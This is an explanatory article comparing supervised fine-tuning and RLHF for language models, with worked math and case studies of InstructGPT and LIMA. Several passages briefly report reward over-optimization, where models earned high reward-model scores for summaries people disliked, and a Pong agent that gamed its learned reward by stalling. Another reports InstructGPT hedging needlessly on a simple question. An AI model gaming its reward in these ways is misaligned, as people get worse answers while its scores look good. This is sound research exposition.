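# Supervised fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how each shapes a model's outputs, and how Google Gemini uses both

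## How examples and rewards each change a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both help turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In SFT, developers give the model prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In RLHF, the model generates its own answers, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Both methods are part of post-training, which is all the training a model receives after its first and longest round on general text.

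Most large chat models go through both SFT and RLHF, with SFT first. OpenAI set this pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* lists the same two steps for Gemini. SFT needs people or other models to supply answers, while RLHF needs people to judge between answers, and the two methods change the model in different ways.

### What a base model does

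A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be a single token, or it may be two, "learn" and "-ing". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

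π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over every answer the model could give. Post-training moves probability from some answers to others.

Pre-training sets the model's initial distribution. The training procedure runs through a huge collection of documents, compares the model's probabilities at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The model learns which words tend to follow others. In Google's example, "jelly" becomes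 more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and".

Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. It contains a great deal of information but continues a question in whatever way similar text tends to continue on the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The largest base version of Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

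In a simplified example, a base model has only three possible responses to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Answer A is another question, "What is the capital of Germany?", as on a quiz sheet. Answer B is "Paris." Answer C is "The capital of France is Paris." Their starting probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change these probabilities in different ways.

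### Learning from demonstrations

SFT keeps the loss function of pre-training (the quantity that training tries to make small) and changes the text. Developers assemble demonstrations, each a prompt with a target answer. Google states that experts usually write the examples, or a model generates them and experts review them. The loss on one demonstration adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of each target token:

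loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A target token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model already gives it probability 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it probability 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore makes its largest corrections where the demonstration differs most from what the model would have produced.

Lambert lists the practical differences between SFT and pre-training. Developers wrap each conversation in special tokens that mark who is speaking, so the model's turn has a recognizable beginning and end. They leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss because the aim is to produce answers, not to predict what users will ask. They also use a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller, because the dataset is small and the model is already capable. For OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, the peak learning rate was thirty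 times lower in SFT than in pre-training.

Suppose the people writing demonstrations for the French question give answer B 60% of the time and answer C 40% of the time. The average loss starts at 1.37 and reaches its minimum, 0.67, when the model's probabilities match how often the writers give each answer, which is 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The loss cannot fall to zero because the writers do not always give the same answer.

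SFT has removed answer A without anyone labeling it as bad, because the probabilities must sum to one and A loses whatever B and C gain. But the model gives B a higher probability than C only because the writers used B more often. The demonstrations don't record whether readers like the full sentence better.

### Learning from comparisons

RLHF begins by collecting that missing information. A labeler reads a prompt with two answers, usually from a recent version of the model, and marks which is better. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and eight-point scales that don't allow a tie. Developers generally reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training on it. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, and both may well be wrong.

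The next step turns these comparisons into a score for any answer. Developers take a language model, often the one that has just been through SFT, and add a small output layer that produces a single number. This is the reward model. To fit it, they use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

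Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. With a gap of 1 point, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave the actual winner. At a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the higher-scoring answer wins and 1.31 if it loses. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer C to B, the total loss is lowest when C scores about 1 point more than B.

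The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards for the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a noisy judge who perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error and picks whichever answer looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. This derivation assumes that the noisy judgments reflect one consistent ranking, but if labelers have different tastes, a single score blends them.

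Suppose the fitted reward model gives A, B and C the scores 0, 1 and 2. The last part of RLHF trains the policy to earn high scores, with a brake:

objective = average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π / π₀) over answers that the policy generates, where π₀ is the model before this stage began. Developers choose the weight β. They penalize this divergence because the reward model only approximates human judgment and is fitted on a limited range of text. A policy that drifts too far from π₀ can produce bad answers that still score well, a failure known as reward over-optimization.

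This objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues and Lambert both derive. Multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then divide by the total Z so that the results sum to one:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

To see why q is the best possible policy, note that its logarithm is log π₀ + r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

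objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals q.

For the French question with β = 1, the multiplication gives 0.5 for A, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 for B and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 for C. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β doubles the exponents and concentrates more of the probability on C. The last column of the table gives KL(π ‖ π₀), the distance used in the penalty.

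| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| After SFT | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

At β = 1, a model that always gave answer C would receive a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 of an unchanged model. The optimal model reaches 1.03 by giving C more often than the unchanged model does, while still giving each of the other answers some of the time.

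SFT earns an average reward of 1.40, the same as the demonstration writers, because it perfectly imitates their mix of B and C and so can't do better than they do. RLHF can exceed the writers' reward. It falls slightly short at β = 1 but passes it at β = 0.5. Zeng and colleagues report that models with SFT alone generally perform worse than models that add a reward model and reinforcement learning, partly because the rewards can lead a model to good answers beyond those in the demonstrations.

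RLHF can also start from the SFT result (0, 0.6, 0.4) instead of the base model. The optimum at β = 1 is then 0 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C, with an average reward of 1.64. SFT removes the unwanted answer A, and RLHF then shifts probability from B to C. No reward can raise a starting probability of zero, because the formula only multiplies it. Real models rarely assign exactly zero to any answer, but a very unlikely one may never come up for the reward model to score.

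### The two updates side by side

Nobody can use the formula for q directly on a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 there are about 10⁵¹ different sequences of just ten tokens. Training therefore goes in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves the objective fastest. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the gradients of the two methods next to each other. Written as directions of improvement, and leaving out the KL penalty, they are:

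SFT: the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the demonstrations

RL: the average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) over answers that the model itself generates

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback both adjust a model's parameters using the gradient ∇ log π(y | x), the change that makes answer y to prompt x more probable. They differ in where y comes from and in the number that multiplies the gradient.

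In SFT, each response y comes from a fixed dataset that somebody else wrote, so training can pull the model toward text it would almost never have produced. RLHF is on-policy, meaning that the current model generates y. The responses therefore change as the model changes, and each update is based on responses the model already has some tendency to give.

The multiplier determines how training treats bad answers. SFT treats every demonstration as equally good, so it gives the model no signal about what to avoid. In reinforcement learning, developers normally subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average for that prompt. Lambert shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes individual steps less noisy. One variant, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each answer's reward. If it draws A,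 B and C once each, A's multiplier is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, B's is 1 − 1 = 0 and C's is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. The update pushes A's probability down and C's up, and doesn't push B's either way.

Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each answer to the French question and converts these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. At the first training step, the SFT gradient on each number is the answer's demonstration frequency minus its current probability, which gives −0.5 for A, +0.3 for B and +0.2 for C. The RL gradient is the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which gives −0.35 for A, +0.09 for B and +0.26 for C. Both methods lower A's number, but SFT raises B's the most and RL raises C's the most.

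Suppose the model could also give a fourth answer, "Paris, on the Seine", which readers love but no demonstration contains. SFT would make it less likely, just as it does A, because SFT treats all answers missing from the demonstrations alike. RL would make it more likely once the model happened to produce it. In a real network the answers share parameters, so training on one good sentence also makes similar sentences more likely, and SFT treats missing answers less uniformly than this small example suggests.

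Jiang and colleagues also rewrite SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. The implied reward is zero unless the model's answer matches the demonstration exactly, in which case it is 1 divided by the model's probability of that answer. At the start of the French example, the reward would be about 3.3 for matching B and 5 for matching C. SFT therefore pushes the model harder toward a demonstrated answer when the model is less likely to produce it. Some researchers regard this as a defect, and one method in the survey multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to cancel the effect. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) fits the gradients of many post-training methods into one formula, with separate terms for the weighting and for the measure of how good an answer is. The methods are related but not interchangeable, because SFT's implied reward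 contains no information about an answer's quality except that somebody chose to write it.

The two methods also give feedback at different scales. A demonstration of C supplies a separate target for every token, while a reward model gives the complete answer a single score. Simpler algorithms apply that score to every token, so they penalize a sound opening paragraph for a mistaken ending. These errors average out only over many samples. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, reduces the problem with another model that estimates, partway through an answer, how well it is likely to turn out. PPO can then credit each token separately. Scoring whole answers also has an advantage, because tone, length and completeness are properties of the whole answer.

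### Covering the demonstrations or concentrating on the best

SFT and RLHF minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. The two directions differ because KL(P ‖ Q) averages log(P / Q) over samples from P, so exchanging P and Q changes both the ratio and the source of the samples.

For SFT, the relevant quantity is KL(demonstrations ‖ model), the forward direction. It equals the SFT loss minus a constant, the unavoidable 0.67 in the French example, so reducing one reduces the other. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if the model's probability for some text in the data approaches zero, the ratio inside the logarithm grows without limit. SFT therefore penalizes a model heavily unless it keeps some probability on everything in the data. This is usually called mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution, or roughly one distinct kind of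 answer.

RLHF reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Its objective was β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q), where π is the model and q is the reward-weighted optimum, so maximizing it means minimizing KL(π ‖ q). The samples now come from the model. If the model never produces a certain good answer, that answer contributes nothing to the sum, and the model is penalized little for ignoring it. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the result mode-seeking, meaning that the model can concentrate on one high-probability kind of answer and neglect the others.

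SFT rules out a policy that always gives answer C, because 60% of the demonstrations give B and the policy never does, which makes its forward divergence from them infinite. RLHF penalizes the same policy only slightly. At β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum gives C a probability of 0.80, so the policy's reverse divergence from it is 0.22.

Both directions still reach zero only when the model matches its target exactly. In the French example, training in either direction would produce that match, so the final probabilities differ between the methods because the targets differ. The direction matters when a model cannot match its target or when training stops before it does, as is normal for a large network.

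*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests how the direction of the divergence affects learning. Its method trains a model to match the probabilities of a teacher, which is a version of the model itself. The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and changed only the divergence, from forward to reverse. On news facts the model had not known before, accuracy was 38% with the forward divergence and 11% with the reverse. On a tool-use task where the model began at 34%, the scores were 66% and 56%. When a model gives a new fact almost no probability, training has almost nothing to reinforce. The experiment used one small model and no human preferences, so it is limited evidence about RLHF as a whole, but it fits the view that examples are better for teaching a model something new.

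Lambert reviews evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities better than SFT does, even though covering a range of outputs might sound safer than concentrating on a few. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on new tasks and found that reinforcement learning achieved similar or larger gains while losing less of what the models could do before. They argue that a pre-trained model already has many modes, and that training it to cover outside examples draws probability away from them, whereas reinforcing the model's own best attempts can leave them in place.

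Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) then found that forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task alone, with a squared correlation of 0.96. When they tested the factors separately, training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole advantage of reinforcement learning, and making bad answers less likely had no discernible effect. The table for the French question shows a similar pattern, though by construction. RLHF at β = 1 gets nearly the same average reward as SFT while moving less than half as far from the starting model.

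### How mistakes compound in imitation

SFT is a form of what robotics researchers call behavioral cloning, in which a system learns to act by copying records of an expert. A known weakness is that the records may not show how to recover from mistakes. In the late 1980s, the developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, trained it on recordings of human driving. They noticed that people never stray far from the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of how to get back to it.

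A language model has the same problem when it generates text. During SFT, it predicts each token from the preceding text of a good demonstration, but in use it predicts each token from what it has written so far. One odd word creates a context unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely, so errors can accumulate as the answer continues.

Lambert gives the classic estimate that if an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would encounter, its total expected error over L steps can grow as fast as ε × L². This is because an error can occur at any of the L steps, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. For example, a model with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of making an error in a 1,000-token answer. In the worst case, that error spoils about 500 tokens on average, so the expected loss is about 50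 tokens. If the model could always recover immediately, the expected loss would be 0.1 tokens.

Training on the model's own output addresses this because the model then learns in the contexts it creates, including those that contain its mistakes. In the robotics setting, an algorithm called DAgger lets the learner act and has the expert label what it should have done at each point, which can reduce the growth from L² to L. RLHF also samples from the learner, but it returns a score instead of a correction.

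The estimate assumes that each step is either right or wrong, but a language model outputs a probability distribution over tokens, and many different tokens may be acceptable. Lambert therefore treats the bound as an analogy, not a guarantee. Zeng and colleagues cite a newer analysis, supported by experiments, in which imitation does not get worse with length, provided that training minimizes the SFT loss exactly. Neural networks cannot minimize the loss exactly, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study that measures how much the remaining error matters. Compounding error is a plausible reason why long answers go wrong after SFT, but how large the effect is in practice remains unknown.

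### What each method costs

Judging text is easier than writing it. A labeler can often tell in a minute or two which of two essays is better, even without being able to write either. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cost more to obtain than preference data. This gives RLHF less of an advantage than it seems to, for two reasons.

Preference data becomes less useful as the model being trained changes. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from that model or a closely related one, so developers have to collect new comparisons from labelers as the model improves. Meta collected preference data in 14 rounds for Llama 2. A typical contract with a data company lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Much of the early data is unusable, and a contract of around $500,000 is considered small. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they don't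 depend on the current model's output.

Demonstrations have also become cheap, because strong models now write most of them. According to Lambert, about 10,000 human-written examples was state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models. Human writers still matter for the hardest reasoning problems. AI has replaced less of the human work in preference data. Academic studies find that AI judgments do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still pay for human comparisons and treat them as a competitive advantage.

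SFT takes less computation than RLHF. It needs one model and a fixed set of texts, and it processes each text in a single pass. RLHF has to generate new answers token by token throughout training, and it uses several models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty and, with PPO, the model that estimates progress partway through an answer. Algorithms such as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out save memory by omitting this last model. Direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons without a reward model or newly generated answers.

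The Allen Institute published unusually full accounts for Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, which Lambert reproduces. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Extending the best reinforcement learning run took 224 GPUs for another 21 days, about 113,000 GPU-hours. The rewards came largely from automatic checks of the answers rather than a model of human preferences, but the work of generating and scoring answers is similar. Even large reinforcement learning runs have been modest compared with pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model in early 2025, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pre-train the underlying model, though the share has grown since.

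Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few training runs. The Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on a smaller model before settling on a recipe.

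## InstructGPT: examples first, then rewards

OpenAI built InstructGPT to turn GPT-3, its 2020 base model, into one that does what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied SFT and then RLHF, the order that later pipelines kept. The paper also reports on models that received SFT but not RLHF, so readers can estimate what RLHF added.

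These results are now history. Pipelines in 2025 and 2026 use mostly model-written demonstrations and take many of their rewards from automatic checks.

### Two forerunners

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognize but not demonstrate. A person would struggle to show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, because no human body moves like it. So they showed a person pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the robot and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices while the robot practiced to earn higher rewards from the model. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

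When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the trained player sometimes avoided losing points but never scored, so the rallies went on and on.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language and compared it with imitation. They used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They trained some models on these summaries with SFT alone, and others with SFT followed by RLHF based on people's comparisons of summaries.

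Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the ones written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. A model that imitated those writers perfectly would be preferred about half the time, so the SFT model fell slightly short of its examples and the RLHF model surpassed them. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

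The comparison was uneven because the RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of closely supervised labeling, while the SFT models imitated what Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from collecting an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. They also ran into reward over-optimization. As they weakened the KL penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people disliked.

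### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers favored people whose judgments agreed with their own. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

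Most prompts came from customers who were trying out an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website, and the labelers wrote the rest. About 96% were in English. Each stage used its own set:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
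| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model's data held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. The researchers built many of the demonstrations from the same instruction by swapping the worked examples in the prompt, so the demonstrations were less varied than you would expect from their number. The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for labeler-written prompts.

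Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, the model began to overfit, getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen. But further passes still improved its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its answers. How well a model predicts a labeler's exact words is evidently a poor measure of how good its answers are. They therefore used the reward model to select the final SFT model, so even the "SFT-only" model benefited a little from preference data.

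OpenAI used a single 6B reward model to train policies of all three sizes, 1.3B, 6B and 175B. A 175B reward model could sometimes predict preferences better, but its training was unstable and using it would have made reinforcement learning require much more compute. OpenAI trained the 6B model for only one pass over the rankings because it quickly overfit with more.

Reinforcement learning used PPO and about 256,000 generated answers, roughly eight per prompt. It started from a separate SFT model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pre-training text mixed in. The SFT and RLHF results therefore don't compare exactly the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The KL penalty had a weight β of 0.02. Among the values tested, people's ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

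The final version has one more term in its objective:

γ × average log π(pre-training text)

Each training step also includes a term, with a weight γ of 27.8, that makes ordinary text from GPT-3's pre-training data more probable. This is meant to preserve abilities that the customer prompts don't exercise. Ouyang and colleagues call the models trained without this term PPO and those trained with it PPO-ptx, and they use the name InstructGPT for the PPO-ptx models.

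For the 175B model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and PPO-ptx took 60, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Because SFT and PPO-ptx use so little computation compared with pre-training, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, though the deployed versions used a slightly different training method from the paper's.

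### What the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. Labelers compared answers from four kinds of model at each size: GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a prompt that began with worked examples, the SFT model and the RLHF model. GPT-3 alone did worst. Adding worked examples clearly improved its ratings, the SFT model did better still, and the RLHF model did best. Adding the pre-training term made little difference to the ratings.

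RLHF made up for a large difference in size. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues chart the win rates at every size and state the exact rates for these comparisons with the 175B models:

| InstructGPT against | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
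| SFT model | 73% |

The last row is the best measure of what RLHF added to SFT. The Bradley-Terry formula roughly divides the total gain between the two. A win rate of 85% over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points, and a win rate of 73% over the SFT model corresponds to a lead of about 1.0. That leaves about 0.7 points for SFT, so RLHF contributed somewhat more than SFT did.

This split is only approximate, because the win rates don't fit a single scale. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 with worked examples would come out slightly ahead of the SFT model, yet labelers ranked it behind. The worked examples were also well chosen, since two of the researchers held a contest to find the best ones and used the reward model to pick the winner.

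Some of the labelers' preferences led to faults in the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

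TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated both true and informative:

| Size | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6B | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175B | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

SFT barely helped the largest model, while RLHF more than doubled its score. But the automatic judge overstated RLHF's gains, according to the paper's acknowledgments. When people rated the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant, and the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

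SFT did better than RLHF on a different kind of truthfulness. In tasks such as summarizing a document, an answer should contain only information from the document. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of such answers, InstructGPT in 17% and the SFT model in 8%. (The InstructGPT paper puts InstructGPT's rate at 21%.) RLHF therefore undid part of SFT's improvement, even though people liked the answers more overall. One possible reason is that labelers prioritized helpfulness when ranking answers for training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The short demonstrations may also have taught the SFT model to write brief answers, which leave less room for made-up information.

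To measure toxicity, the team gave the models unfinished sentences to complete and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. When told to be respectful, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.233, the SFT model 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196, where lower is better. SFT accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With no instruction, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, GPT-3 scored 0.285, the SFT model 0.256 and InstructGPT 0.400.

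RLHF made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic, but they also liked its completions least, perhaps because many were very short or broken. None of the training reduced bias on two tests of social stereotypes.

### The alignment tax

Training on what customers wanted made the models worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, because it gives developers a reason to prefer a model without the training. The table shows the 175B models' scores on four standard benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

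| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

SFT alone lowered all four scores, and PPO lowered them further. The size of the tax also depends on the prompt. With worked examples, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, about the same as GPT-3's 35.3, which suggests that it could still do the task but now needed examples to answer in the expected form. The PPO model, also given examples, scored only 27.8. However, on a test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% for PPO.

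These losses seem to conflict with the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning damaged existing abilities less than SFT did. But the PPO models had been through both stages, and nobody adjusted the comparison for how far each model had moved from GPT-3.

The pre-training term recovered much of the loss, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3B model, the team raised β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. The scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty probably worked less well because it only measures changes in the model's answers to customer prompts, so translation and reading comprehension can get worse without raising it much. The pre-training text covers a far wider range of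 language.

### Other judges and unequal data

The labelers who rated the final models had also produced the training data, so a model trained to please these 40 people would be expected to do well in their ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same companies, who had not taken the screening test or contributed any training data. This group ranked the models similarly and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

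In a second check, the team divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers in the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so both figures are close to what one could hope for.

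These checks make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of individual labelers through RLHF. They are weaker evidence of what people in general prefer, because both groups of labelers came from the same suppliers and worked for the same researchers, and the customers who wrote the prompts never judged the answers.

The unequal data is a larger problem for comparing the methods. RLHF used the SFT demonstrations, then added rankings for 33,207 prompts, a further 31,144 prompts and about 12 times as much computation as SFT. Its training prompts were also closer to the test prompts. Customers wrote all of the test and reinforcement learning prompts and 80% of the reward model prompts, but only 11% of the SFT prompts.

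More examples alone would not have been enough. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the SFT model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic tasks lean toward classification and questions with short answers, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

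Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how the model would have performed if labelers had spent their ranking time writing more answers to customer prompts. They also didn't test SFT on the highest-ranked answers, which they suggest as a simpler alternative. The 73% win rate therefore measures the benefit of the entire second stage, including its extra data and labor, and the share that comes from reinforcement learning is unknown.

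## LIMA: a thousand chosen examples and no rewards

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Meta and several universities, made a strong case that good demonstrations could replace the reward stage. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), they fine-tuned a base model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF more often than the reverse.

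### Choosing the examples

The team wanted prompts that varied widely and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. Most of the examples came from community websites:

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit creative writing | 150 | 274 |
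| Super-Natural Instructions (academic tasks) | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The team took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and paired each with its top answer if readers had given that answer a score of at least 10. A filter removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. The team also used the titles of wikiHow articles as prompts and their text as answers. These articles are so long that they supplied about half of all the answer tokens. Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so the team picked stories from Reddit by hand.

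The researchers wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers refused some or all of each request and explained why.

The base model was Meta's LLaMA 65B. Training made 15 passes over the examples in batches of 32, or fewer than 500 updates. As with InstructGPT, the model's answers improved even while it got worse at predicting unseen text. The team therefore chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by hand, using 50 held-out prompts. Human judgment of the model's own answers was used only to choose when to stop.

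### How people rated LIMA

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts:

| Other model | LIMA better | Tie | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

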